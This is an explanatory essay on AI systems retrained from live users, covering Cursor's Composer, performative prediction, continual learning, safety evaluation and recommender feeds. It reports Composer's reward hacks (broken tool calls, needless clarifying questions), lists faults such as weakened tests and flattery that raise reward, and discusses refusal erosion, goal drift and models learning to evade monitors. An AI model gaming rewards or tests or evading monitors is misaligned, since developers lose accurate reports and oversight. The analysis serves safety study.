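*Reward hacking* is behaviour that earns a high reward without doing what the designers wanted. Jackson and colleagues report two cases in Composer's online training.

In the first, Composer learned to make broken tool calls. An agent acts by sending commands to tools, for example to open a file, and Cursor originally discarded any training example in which the command was invalid. To use invented numbers, if success earns 1, failure earns −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of succeeding at a hard task, an honest attempt has an expected reward of −0.6. A broken command avoids this expected penalty because Cursor discards the example. Training therefore made honest attempts at hard tasks less likely, and broken commands became relatively more common without ever needing to be rewarded.

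Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as failures. In the example, a broken call would then earn −1, so an honest attempt would always score at least as well. Jackson and colleagues don't say how the company noticed the problem.

In the second case, Composer asked clarifying questions to avoid making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on its edits, so code it didn't write couldn't lower that part of the reward. Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never weakened, however often Composer did it. The share of answers containing edits fell steeply. Cursor caught this by monitoring that share, and changed the reward to stabilise it.

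The second hack closely resembles what Cursor wanted from Tab. In both cases, the model could avoid a penalty by doing less. Cursor considered it an improvement when Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, but a fault when Composer made fewer edits. An automated system could not have distinguished the improvement from the fault using the numbers alone.

### What users punish and what they reward

Jackson and colleagues accept that online training increases the risk of reward hacking, because the model can exploit faults anywhere in the chain from data collection to reward. But they argue that reward hacking is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users trying to get work done will object, so each attempted hack effectively alerts developers to a problem they can fix.

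Neither of their examples supports this very well. They credit monitoring, not users, with discovering the second hack, and don't say how the first was discovered. Users presumably disliked broken commands and needless questions, but if so, their annoyance didn't affect the reward enough to stop either behaviour. In the first case it couldn't have, because Cursor was discarding the examples in which the commands failed.

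The argument also assumes that the reward captures what users want, but the reward can only reflect what they notice in time to affect it. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a fault that appears a month later is unlikely to lower the reward for the edit that caused it. The effects in this table are inferred from that delay, not from results that Cursor has published.

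| Fault | What the user probably sees within an hour | Likely effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Code that doesn't run | An error | Lower |
| An edit to the wrong file | An unwanted change, which the user reverses | Lower |
| A weakened test that now passes | A task that looks finished | Higher |
| A security flaw in working code | Nothing | None, or higher if the flawed code was quicker to write |
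| Unjustified confidence or praise | A pleasant answer | Higher |

The last three faults could leave Cursor's published measures unchanged or even improve them, because the edit would stay in the code and the user would have no complaint. Veracode's test of Claude showed that security flaws are common enough for this to matter.

GPT-4o's flattery is further evidence against relying on users to catch reward hacks, since the people who objected to it did so in public, where their objections didn't affect the reward. Programmers may be stricter judges than people chatting about their lives, because code often fails visibly. That is a reason to expect fewer visible hacks, but the model would still be rewarded for hacks that users don't notice.

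Simulated training also has problems. According to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), Cursor found more reward hacking when it trained Composer 2.5 on a larger number of artificial tasks, and diagnosed it with automated monitoring tools. Training on real users removes one opportunity to cheat, since there is no simulation for the model to recognise, which makes it a useful addition to monitoring but a poor replacement for it.

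Longer tasks may improve the feedback. Jackson and colleagues expect users to return to an agent only every few hours and to judge a complete result instead of a single edit. Those later judgments would catch some faults that an early reaction misses. Waiting for them would also slow the training loop, so Cassano expects the interval between checkpoints to grow.

### Training on data the model has shaped

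A deployed model also changes the people and code it will learn from next, which is a problem even if the reward has no loopholes. Programmers learn which requests work, people who dislike the tool stop using it, and Composer increasingly reads code it wrote.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a mathematical theory of such feedback. One of their examples is a bank that predicts that a borrower may default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the data that result from deploying a model with weights θ. Each retraining finds the weights that fit the data produced by the previous model:

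θ(t+1) = the θ that minimises the average loss on data from D(θ(t)).

If this process reaches weights that retraining no longer changes, the model is *performatively stable*. Whether it gets there depends on three numbers:

- ε limits how much the data change when the weights change by a given amount;
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their best values;
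- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the data or the weights change.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that when two versions of the model are each retrained on the data they produced, the distance between them is multiplied by at most εβ/γ. If ε is less than γ/β, this factor is below 1, so the distance shrinks with every round and the process settles on a single stable model. A sharply curved loss helps because its lowest point moves less when the data shift.

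A model with one weight shows both outcomes. Suppose θ is the number of paragraphs of explanation an assistant gives. Users would want one paragraph if they had never had any, but they get used to what they receive, so after a version that gives θ paragraphs they want 1 + εθ. Retraining gives them exactly that:

θ(t+1) = 1 + εθ(t).

With squared error as the loss, β equals γ, so the process settles if ε is below 1. Starting from zero, it goes as follows.

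| Retrainings | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3 | 3.31 |
| 10 | 1.998 | 10 | 15.9 |
| 50 | 2.000 | 50 | 1,164 |

For any ε other than 1, the value after t retrainings is (εᵗ − 1)/(ε − 1). With ε = 0.5, this approaches 2. With ε = 1.1, it grows without limit and reaches about 1,164 paragraphs after 50 retrainings. Real users would object long before then, so ε would not stay at 1.1, but 50 retrainings take only ten days at five checkpoints a day.

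The paths to the two unequal outcomes share a first step and differ by only 0.6 paragraphs after the second, so early results may not show which path a system is on. A stable result may also be far from what users originally wanted. With ε = 0.5, users end up with twice as much explanation as they would have chosen at first, even though the result fits their current preferences perfectly by every measure.

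A stable model also does not necessarily have the lowest loss. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. To fill in some numbers, suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time if the forecast is 50%, and every 10 points added to the forecast add 2 points to the true chance. Retraining settles on a forecast of 75%, which matches the true chance. But a forecast of 83% has a slightly lower average squared error, although the true chance is then only 77%. The higher forecast makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the average squared error by more than the forecast's inaccuracy adds. A system that took its own influence into account could therefore lower its loss by making people more predictable, even if its forecasts became less accurate.

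Sudden reactions to a model's predictions can prevent it from ever stabilizing. For example, a traffic app might predict an empty road, sending every driver there and causing a jam. After retraining, the app would predict a jam, so drivers would stay away and the road would be empty again. Retraining would alternate between the two predictions forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) discusses how retraining can break down when the data respond in jumps.

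These results don't establish whether Composer's training is stable. The main theorem requires a loss with a single bowl-shaped minimum, which large neural networks don't have, though *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) shows that retraining can converge without one if the data respond to the model in a suitable way. The theorem also covers full retraining, whereas Cursor adjusts Composer's weights a little in each loop. Perdomo and colleagues prove a similar result for single training steps, but with a stricter limit on ε. Both of their results assume that the same model always produces the same data, which is unlikely because programmers keep learning and changing tools.

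The theory is still useful for deciding what to measure. A developer could give different groups different versions of a model for a few weeks and measure how far their requests and reactions diverge, to get a rough estimate of ε. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) connects this theory to retraining language models, including the known risk that a model repeatedly trained on generated text stops producing rarer kinds of text.

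### Who else trains this way

In September 2025 Jain wrote that most other providers trained on fixed datasets or the work of paid labellers, and gave users a new model only every few months. Many also use feedback from their products, usually through *periodic post-training*, in which the company collects reactions over some time, trains a candidate model offline and then decides whether to release it. OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings this way for GPT-4o. In online training, the company trains each version on data from users' interactions with the previous one, and soon releases it to collect more.

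The closest candidate among the large chatbots is xAI's Grok 4.20, which entered public beta on 17 February 2026. According to BASENOR's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026), Elon Musk confirmed in March that xAI was upgrading it every week. Aigazine describes a weekly cycle in which xAI deploys the model, collects feedback, trains on it and checks the result in A/B tests. If accurate, this is a slower form of the same loop. But BASENOR and Aigazine are weak secondary sources, and neither establishes that xAI updated the weights from users' reactions every week. The weekly upgrades could equally have been ordinary post-training on a short schedule.

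Live testing alone doesn't count as training a model on its users. xAI silently served an earlier Grok release, Grok 4.1, to some users from 1 to 14 November 2025. People preferred the new model to the old one in 64.78% of comparisons, according to an xAI report carried by LexisNexis. The company then released the model under its own name. Users' reactions helped xAI judge the model, but that doesn't mean xAI trained it on them.

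Smaller companies may use online training without publishing anything about it. Dzhulgakov says Fireworks helps many customers with reinforcement learning, but doesn't say that any besides Cursor trains continuously on live users.

SpaceX, which had already merged with xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the editor became Grok Build on 30 November. It is unclear whether Composer's online training continued under the new owner, or whether SpaceX has applied the method to Grok. As of late 2026, Tab and Composer are the only well-documented cases among widely used language models, and the evidence that Cursor was still training them this way dates from the spring.

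## Models that keep learning after release

Composer's weights change every few hours in response to what users do, but Cursor still decides whether to deploy each checkpoint and serves it to users in general. Some systems adapt by themselves to the person or company using them. This is *continual learning*, and it can change a system's behaviour even when the provider has released no update.

### Four levels of adaptation

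Pacchiardi and colleagues sort systems by what carries experience from one exchange to the next.

| Level | What changes | How long it lasts | Use in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | – | Single requests with no history or memory |
| Learning within a session | The text in the model's context window | Until the session ends | Nearly all chatbots and agents |
| Learning through stored memory | Notes, files or databases that the system writes and later reads | Until someone deletes them | Common in chatbots and coding assistants |
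| Learning through changed weights | The model's weights | Until further training or a reset | Mostly research |

The *context window* is the text a model can take into account at once. A system can combine several levels. New releases and fine-tuning that a customer orders don't count as continual learning, because each is a one-off change that a person decides to make.

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a system by its internal state z, which includes the conversation so far, any stored memories and the weights. The system draws its answer y to an input x from the probability distribution p(y | z, x). After each exchange, the state changes:

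new z = U(z, x, y, r),

where r is the reaction of the user or the tools, and U stands for the system's way of learning. In a frozen system, z never changes, so a test result applies to every user until the provider's next update. In the other three, the result describes the system in one state, usually the one it had on release day.

### Memory in products, weights in research

In December 2025 Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would probably get "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Others expected it to take longer. *Perspectives on continual learning*, which collects such forecasts, includes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's median estimate of 2032 for an AI that learns office work on the job as easily as a person does.

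Whether Douglas was right depends on whether notes count as learning. In February 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected context and *skills* (files of instructions that an agent loads when it needs them) to be good enough within the year. An account from Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, gives this view some support. He reported that Claude Opus 4.6 looked through his old projects before starting a new one and warned him about the kind of data problem he had run into two months earlier.

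But if "solved" means that a model's weights learn from each user, the prediction had not come true by late November 2026, at least not in any well-documented chatbot from a large provider. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* gives two reasons for keeping weights frozen. If every piece of feedback changed them, malicious users could easily make a model racist, and even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its earlier training.

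The newest announcements about weights concern research. On 27 October 2026, Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni published Google Research's *The sleep framework*. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, the model first holds new information in fast, short-term components. In a scheduled offline phase, it moves this information into previously dormant weights, so that new facts don't overwrite old ones, and then trains on examples it has generated. When the model learned to translate one new language after another, its performance on the earlier ones hardly fell. People still set the training rules, and Search Engine Journal treats use in Google's products as a future possibility.

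About three weeks later, Fan, Liu and nine colleagues claimed in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) that a model with 27 billion weights had improved itself by editing some of them directly, without training. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the model submitted an edit in three of eight reported sessions and withdrew its edits in the other five. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The other two raised it by 4.0 and 0.5 points, and the smaller gain could be chance. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate, and three smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves. The Rio Times found no independent replication. The model was also practising mathematics, which is very different from learning a job from its users.

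### One name, many systems

A company that releases several checkpoints a day still moves all its users to the same new version each time. A tester who falls behind can skip some checkpoints and compare the newest one with a fixed reference version. But if every copy learns from its own users, the copies become different from one another, and there is no single newest version to test.

Copies can drift apart even if they all have similar users. Suppose, as a toy example, that each copy of an assistant starts with two notes in its memory, an instruction to be cautious and an instruction to be permissive. For each request, it picks a note at random, follows it, and saves another note of the same kind. After many requests, the share of permissive notes settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. A tenth of the copies end up following permissive notes more than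 90% of the time, and another tenth less than 10% of the time. The copies all have the same name and weights, so identifying models by a hash of their weights would count them as one model.

Testing every copy is rarely practical. If a provider had 10,000 business customers and tested each one's copy on 3,800 items, about enough to detect a fall in score from 90% to 88%, a single round would take 38 million answers. The provider could test a random sample of copies instead. If 1% of the copies have developed some fault, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The provider can then estimate how common the fault is, but a customer outside the sample still doesn't know whether its own copy has it. The copies may also contain confidential material that customers won't let a tester see.

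If a provider changes a model's weights but keeps its memories, the new model reads notes that the old one wrote. Testing the new model with an empty memory doesn't cover that combination. Mowshowitz points out a different problem with learning through weights. When a better base model comes out every few months, a company has to repeat the learning each time or stay one model behind.

### A coding assistant joins a security team

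In *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026), Fazl Barez imagines a coding assistant called CodeBot that passes its evaluation before release. At that point, it refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default.

Suppose a company's security team then uses CodeBot for six months. The team's job is to break into the company's systems before criminals do, so its members ask for working attacks. When CodeBot refuses, they truthfully explain that they have permission.

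Some invented numbers show how this could wear down a refusal. CodeBot starts out as if it had met ten people who claimed to have permission, eight of them honest, and it helps only if it puts the chance of honesty at 95% or more. After n further honest requests, its estimate is

(8 + n) / (10 + n),

which reaches 95% at n = 30. With two such requests a week, CodeBot starts to help in the fourth month. In the fifth, someone steals a team member's password and makes the same request, and CodeBot writes the attack. A real system wouldn't have such a tidy formula, but any system that learns from satisfied users could pick up the same pattern. Barez calls this refusal erosion.

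The team's work could also make its copy of CodeBot better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so the original test would understate what that copy can do. A second evaluator who opens a new account would find that CodeBot refuses such requests, as the first report says. Both evaluators' results would be correct for the system they tested but would not apply to the team's copy.

CodeBot may not have gone wrong. The security team needs an assistant that helps with authorised attacks, and the release-day version was a nuisance to it. Comparing the team's copy with that version would show that it had changed a great deal, but somebody would still have to decide which changes to keep.

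The effect of the same six months would depend on where CodeBot's learning was stored. If it learned only within a session, the thief would have to establish trust again in a new one. If it had stored memory, it might keep a note that the team has permission to attack company systems, and an administrator could find that note and make it stricter. If the lesson were in the weights, the administrator would have no such note to find or change.

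### Testing histories instead of versions

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose that evaluators study a system's *trajectory*, the path its behaviour takes as it learns. Before release, evaluators would estimate which behaviours the system can reach and how likely each is. After release, they would forecast how a particular copy's behaviour will change.

To map what a system can become, evaluators would run many copies through long simulated histories. In some, evaluators would write every request in advance, including an attacker's. In others, simulated users would react to the system's answers, or the system would choose its own next step. At regular intervals, evaluators would switch off learning, run ordinary safety and capability tests, and then switch learning back on. For CodeBot, some histories would cover six months with a security team, and others might cover six months with a school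 or a bank.

The number of histories limits what such a study can establish. If 1,000 simulated histories produce no dangerous copy, the evaluators can be 95% confident that the probability of one is below about 0.3%. With 10,000 customers, that still allows for up to 30 dangerous copies. The estimate also assumes that the simulated users behave like real ones. When OpenAI replayed ChatGPT conversations, it had trouble forecasting some behaviours even one answer ahead.

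The simulated histories would also provide training data for a *predictive monitor*. Each training example would pair a system's state and the interactions that followed with its measured behaviour some time later. The provider would run the monitor on real copies to get a warning early enough to step in. In the example with the two notes, nobody could predict a copy's long-run share of permissive notes on the first day, but once the copy had 80 permissive notes out of 102, that share would very probably be within about 8 percentage points of 78%.

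Pacchiardi and colleagues propose both tools but don't report having built either for a commercial system. The nearest precedent they cite is a statistical model by Bigelow and colleagues that predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence builds up within one session. Existing benchmarks of continual learning mostly measure whether a system improves. For example, *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) describes one that separates what a model could do at the start from what it gained through experience.

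### Why forecasts may fail

Pacchiardi and colleagues give two reasons why their own proposal might not work. One is that tiny differences in experience might grow exponentially, as they do in the weather. Suppose the difference between two copies starts at a thousandth of the size that would matter and doubles every ten sessions. It would matter after 100 sessions, and an evaluator who measured the starting state a thousand times more precisely would gain only another 100 sessions of useful forecasts.

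A system might also have several *attractors*, patterns of behaviour that nearby states move towards and then stay in. If all the simulated histories start near a harmless attractor, they will all end there and will not show whether a harmful one exists. Stored memories could create attractors, because old notes influence which notes the system uses and writes next. An attacker could look for inputs that push a copy from one attractor to another, and the copy might stay there after the attack ends.

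Both problems are easier to demonstrate than to rule out. One pair of nearly identical copies that rapidly diverge shows that a system is sensitive to small differences, but no number of pairs that stay similar proves that it isn't. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider both problems plausible in current designs but have not measured how serious they are.

They think developers can avoid these problems by choosing designs that are easier to forecast. One such design is *contractive* learning, which brings different states closer together at each step, like the stable case in Perdomo and colleagues' theory of retraining. Developers could also limit how much experience a copy accumulates, or have software pause or undo the learning when forecasts become unreliable. These measures would make a system more predictable by making it adapt less, and customers who bought it for its adaptability may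 not accept that. The paper acknowledges that adopting the measures would be voluntary.

### Methods that assume a static model

Much of AI safety practice depends on models not changing after release. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (Chan, 2026) discusses two examples. System cards and similar documents report benchmark and red-teaming results for the model at release, and current evaluations cost too much to repeat continually. The main alignment methods, including reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback, are a large and expensive part of training, so developers can't rerun them every time a copy learns something.

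Cheaper tests might not solve this, because a system that keeps learning could adapt to repeated tests. A provider can avoid the problem by testing a copy with learning switched off, but an outsider using the ordinary product may not have that option.

Chan thinks two existing methods might still work. One is to use classifiers that check a model's inputs and outputs during use, so they don't depend on a test done before release. The other is *metamorphic testing*, which checks whether two related inputs get the same answer, even if the right answer changes over time. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, both before and after the laws change. A tester could check whether CodeBot treats a dangerous request the same way in a formal test as in a casual chat. Chan notes that nobody has yet applied these methods to continual learning, and that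 they aren't sufficient even for today's models.

She also asks whether solving continual learning "in the right ways" would remove the problem, since a model that doesn't forget might also keep its safety training. This would help against catastrophic forgetting. But even a perfect memory of its safety training might not have preserved CodeBot's refusals, which weakened because the model learned something new that was true of its users.

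### Goals that change after release

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of the series *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, describes three ways a system's goals could change after release, which would be a larger change than a weakened refusal.

Developers choose the data for post-training, but a system that learns on the job learns from whatever the job involves. People who work in sales often become better at manipulating others, and an AI that learns from sales work might too. A system might also reflect on its goals, for example when two of them conflict, and replace them with a simpler principle, as some people move from everyday morality to utilitarianism. If the system had lasting memory, it would keep that conclusion after the conversation ended. One copy could also pass its goals to others through shared memories or weight updates.

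The post also argues that safety training would lose its "last-mover advantage". Safety training now comes near the end of development, so nothing the model learns from users can alter it in the weights. If the model keeps learning after release, later training can undo it. The model could also acquire dangerous knowledge that its developer had removed from the pre-training data. Continued learning could weaken monitoring too, since a model that learns from a monitor's verdicts is in effect being trained to evade it. The post suggests updating the model only on outputs the monitor has approved.

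Some changes in a model's behavior after release may not require new weights. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that a mostly well-behaved model could adopt a harmful goal in rare situations that tests don't reproduce, and that the goal could then spread through shared code, memory files or the internet. Its main example is the period when xAI's Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X, although Redwood doesn't determine how much of that was due to spread. Redwood considers dangerous spread of this kind quite unlikely with current models. Of the company safety reports it reviewed, only Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos explicitly discussed the possibility.

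Safety researchers disagree about how much the goals of systems that keep learning will change. *Perspectives on continual learning* reports a small survey, which it describes as fairly low-effort. Eight of nine respondents expected these systems to reflect on their goals, but only three of seven expected the goals of early, economically transformative systems to drift significantly as a result. One respondent thought systems would reflect mostly when their goals conflict or give no clear guidance, so a system with a single consistent goal would have less reason to change it. Another thought that the problem with using one untrusted model to monitor another is reasoning that people can't read, rather than continual learning in particular, but agreed that continual learning could help a system learn to get past a trusted monitor.

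A commenter on the safety post objected that it left out *wireheading*, in which a system takes control of its own reward. The reply conceded that wireheading deserved a mention and that continual learning makes it more likely, but argued that it could also happen during ordinary training. The same commenter thought continual learning could have benefits too, because an AI and its overseer could improve together, and what a system chooses to remember might reveal its values better than its answers do. The point about memory seems right as long as nobody rewards the system for notes that look good.

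The post lists other benefits, including faster correction. If a copy misbehaves in an unfamiliar situation, the developer could quickly teach it to do better. But it is uncertain whether methods that teach new skills well will also teach alignment well.

### Memories that people can read

How worrying this is depends largely on where the learning is stored. Barez points out that if a system retrieves harmful information from a document, someone can delete the document. Nobody knows how to reliably remove information stored in the weights. A provider that has kept the original checkpoint can go back to it, but this discards everything else the copy has learned.

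Weights may become easier to read. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had determined from another model's weights that the model played the video game Pong. Astra also repaired a small language model by editing 0.016% of its weights, which raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. But the models it examined were thousands of times smaller than Astra, and a known bug is easier to find than something unwanted that a model has learned without anyone noticing.

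Written memory has weaknesses too. One survey respondent doubted that people could review it all, because there might be so much text that they would miss even obvious signals between copies. Some systems could store memories as numbers instead of words. Text is also easy to copy, so a harmful set of notes could spread to other systems without anyone stealing the weights.

The safety post still favors readable memory, and considers it somewhat unlikely that companies will publicly release systems whose weights can change without limit. It is less confident about developers of open models, whose releases could put pressure on everyone else. Much depends on what a system can achieve by using notes. Steven Byrnes, whom the post quotes, doubts that language models can ever build whole new fields of knowledge by themselves, and is sure that they couldn't do it through the context window alone.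 If he is right about the context window, companies that want AI to do original science will have a strong reason to let the weights change, perhaps at first only in internal systems.

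## What continuously retrained recommender systems show

A recommender system chooses which posts, videos or products each person sees. Companies such as Meta, Google and ByteDance constantly retrain the systems behind their feeds and give the public no version names. Billions of people use these feeds, which are the longest-running precedent for a deployed model that is never finished.

### How a click changes the model

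*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The paper names BytePlus Recommend, which ByteDance sells to other businesses, as a product that uses the system, but doesn't mention TikTok. ByteDance retrains the system constantly because people's interests can shift from one minute to the next, whereas language hardly changes over centuries.

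A Monolith model has two kinds of parameters. *Embeddings* are lists of numbers that represent individual users and items, and they make up most of the model's several terabytes. *Dense weights* belong to a neural network that all users share, which combines the embeddings to predict, for example, whether someone will click. User actions change the model as follows:

1. A user clicks or likes something, and the software logs the action.
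2. A second program matches the action with the data behind that recommendation, even if the user took days to act.
3. The training servers adjust the model on the resulting example.
4. About once a minute, the software copies every embedding that has changed to the servers that make recommendations.
5. Once a day, when traffic is lowest, it copies the dense weights too.

Users at three in the afternoon therefore get embeddings that are a minute old and dense weights from the night before. Liu and colleagues accept this mismatch because they noticed no loss of quality. They save a full copy of the training servers only once a day, to recover from crashes. Unless ByteDance keeps other records, nobody could later restore the exact model that made a particular recommendation that afternoon.

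More frequent updates make the predictions slightly better. On a public set of advertising data, Liu and colleagues measured how often the model scored an advert that a user clicked above one that the user ignored. It did so about 79.4% of the time without online training, 79.66% with updates every five hours, and 79.80% with updates every half hour. In a week-long test on one of ByteDance's own advertising models, online training improved on ordinary training by 14% to 18%. They conclude that the interval between updates should be as short as possible. Cursor's incentives also led it toward short intervals for its Tab model.

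### What holdout groups reveal

An operator can't test every state of such a system before users get it, but it can test the larger changes that engineers make, such as a new ranking goal, and monitor the rest. *Metric alarms* alert engineers when a number such as clicks or user complaints leaves its normal range. Most of the testing is A/B testing. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 26 experts, reports that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year, and that a typical one lasts from three days to three months.

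Some operators also keep a *holdout group*, a random share of users who stay on an older ranking for months or years while everyone else gets the updates. Operators can compare newer rankings against this group, as they would against a fixed reference version, and can also measure how people respond over time.

Short tests usually lead to the same decision as longer ones. In 200 A/B tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months 95% of the time. But Sigerson and colleagues report that reversals are more common when a change affects the quality of what people see, and give these examples.

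| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality signals from a group's ranking | After one month, more activity on most measures | After two years, less activity |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | After three weeks, watch time down 0.5% | After three months, watch time higher than in the holdout group |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent at first | After a year, more time spent |

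Facebook called the group without the quality signals its "minimal integrity holdout". The signals against clickbait and "ad farms" had the largest effect. A team with only the one-month result could have removed these signals for everyone and recorded a success.

Effects can also take longer to develop than a test lasts. On social media, a ranking change can take around a month to produce half its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a seven-day test shows only about 15% of the eventual effect.

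*Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) shows mathematically how a change that permanently harms a system can look like a success in a test. To use invented numbers, suppose 100 casual and 100 loyal users join a platform each month. If 50% of casual users and 95% of loyal users stay each month, the platform settles at 200 casual and 2,000 loyal users. An update then raises casual users' retention to 65% and lowers loyal users' to 94%.

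| Months after the update | Casual users | Loyal users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 2,000 | 2,200 |
| 1 | 230 | 1,980 | 2,210 |
| 3 | 262 | 1,944 | 2,206 |
| 4 | 270 | 1,927 | 2,197 |
| 24 | 286 | 1,742 | 2,028 |

The update would look better in a one-month test, but by the fourth month the platform has fewer users than it started with, and the total keeps falling towards about 1,950.

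A holdout also reveals when apparent gains aren't real. Suppose a company tests 1,000 changes that have no effect, and that chance alone gives the results a standard deviation of 0.1%. About 25 of the changes will look significantly beneficial, with an average apparent gain of 0.23%. If the company launches those 25, the gains in its test reports will add up to nearly 6%, but the holdout will show no difference.

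Few companies keep many long holdouts, because maintaining an old ranking takes engineering work and denies some users a better product. *SQR* (2018) says most long holdouts end without anyone learning anything, and recommends them only for answering a clear question. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023) predict long-term effects from short tests in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*. Their method beat existing ones in two WeChat experiments with over a million users each, but Sigerson and colleagues still see no substitute for a well-run long experiment.

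Continuous retraining also makes it hard to keep a holdout fixed. Even if engineers leave the old ranking rules alone, a model that trains on new data, including data from users who have the new ranking, will keep changing. Giving the holdout its own data stream would stop this mixing, but its model might then learn from far less data than the main one and perform worse for that reason alone.

### Facebook's ranking fault

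Facebook *demotes* some posts, such as those that outside fact-checkers have found dubious, so that fewer people see them. On 31 March 2022 The Verge published details of an internal report on a fault in this process. According to the extract in the Social Science Research Council's *Facebook News Feed bug mistakenly elevates misinformation, Russian state media*, engineers noticed a sudden surge of misinformation in October 2021. The feed was promoting posts that it should have suppressed, and views rose by as much as 30% worldwide.

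The engineers couldn't find the cause. The surge subsided after a few weeks, then came back repeatedly until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022. Many news reports, including Carpenter's *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage* (2022), said the surge had lasted six months, though the dates suggest about five. A Protocol report, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Facebook boosted harmful posts due to 'massive ranking failure' bug* (2022), dates the bug itself to 2019, about two years before anyone noticed its effects.

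The scale of the harm is disputed. The internal report said the fault had exposed up to half of all News Feed views to "integrity risks". Joe Osborne, a spokesman for Facebook's parent company Meta, said it affected "only a very small number of views", according to The Jakarta Post (2022). He added that most posts were never eligible for demotion and that other protections, such as fact-checking labels, had kept working. Both accounts could be true if half of all views went through the faulty ranking but few of those views included a post that Facebook meant to demote.

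Futurism reports that Osborne also said the bug had no "meaningful, long-term impact on our metrics". This is weak reassurance, because Facebook's own holdout had shown that worse content can raise activity for a while. An alarm that tracked only overall activity would probably have missed the bug. Engineers noticed its effects because they were also tracking misinformation, but they took about five months to trace those effects to the bug.

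### The 2020 election experiment

A feed can also change during an experiment outside researchers are running on it. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess and colleagues gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a feed that showed the newest posts first during the 2020 US election, while a control group kept the default algorithm. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. The change had no significant effect on polarisation over the three-month study. Meta cited the paper to support its claim that Facebook doesn't polarise Americans.

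But Facebook had changed the default algorithm during the study. After the vote, it took temporary emergency measures to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, *Science*, September 2024) shows that these measures reduced the amount of misinformation that the control group saw. Readers of the study could therefore have wrongly concluded that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation.

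A hypothetical example shows how the comparison could reverse. Suppose the ordinary algorithm shows people 10 untrustworthy posts in every 1,000, a chronological feed shows 8, and the emergency version shows 6. An experiment during the emergency would find that the chronological feed increases exposure from 6 to 8. The same experiment a few months later, with the ordinary algorithm back in place, would find a decrease from 10 to 8. Random assignment can't prevent this reversal, because it makes the two groups of users comparable but doesn't keep the algorithm the same.

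The critique is strongest on exposure to misinformation. It establishes that the experiment tested an unusual version of Facebook's algorithm, but not that the ordinary version polarises people.

The study's researchers replied in a letter that *Science* published with the critique. Michael Wagner, the project's independent rapporteur, told the journal's editor that Facebook had publicly said it was changing the algorithm, but that the researchers hadn't discussed this widely, according to Courthouse News. Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* reports that *Science* accepted in an editorial that the emergency measures may have influenced the paper's conclusions.

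Meta funded the study and supplied 12 of its co-authors. Meta says it had no right to approve the paper before publication, according to UCD, the Dublin university where one of the critics works. The problem with the control group would exist even if Meta had no influence on the paper. A dated record of every change to the ranking would have let the researchers analyse the weeks before and after the emergency measures separately.

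### How long an audit finding lasts

Researchers without a platform's cooperation often use *sock puppets*, automated accounts that behave like users and record what the platform shows them. In March 2021, *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues, 2021) repeated parts of another team's mid-2019 audit. Tomlein and colleagues expected an improvement because YouTube had since promised to reduce harmful conspiracy theories.

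The researchers used their accounts to watch videos that promoted conspiracy theories and recorded what YouTube recommended next. They scored each recommended video −1 if it debunked the theory, 0 if it was neutral and 1 if it promoted the theory. The table gives the average scores.

| Topic | Mid-2019 | March 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 9/11 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Chemtrails | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Flat earth | −0.16 | −0.15 |
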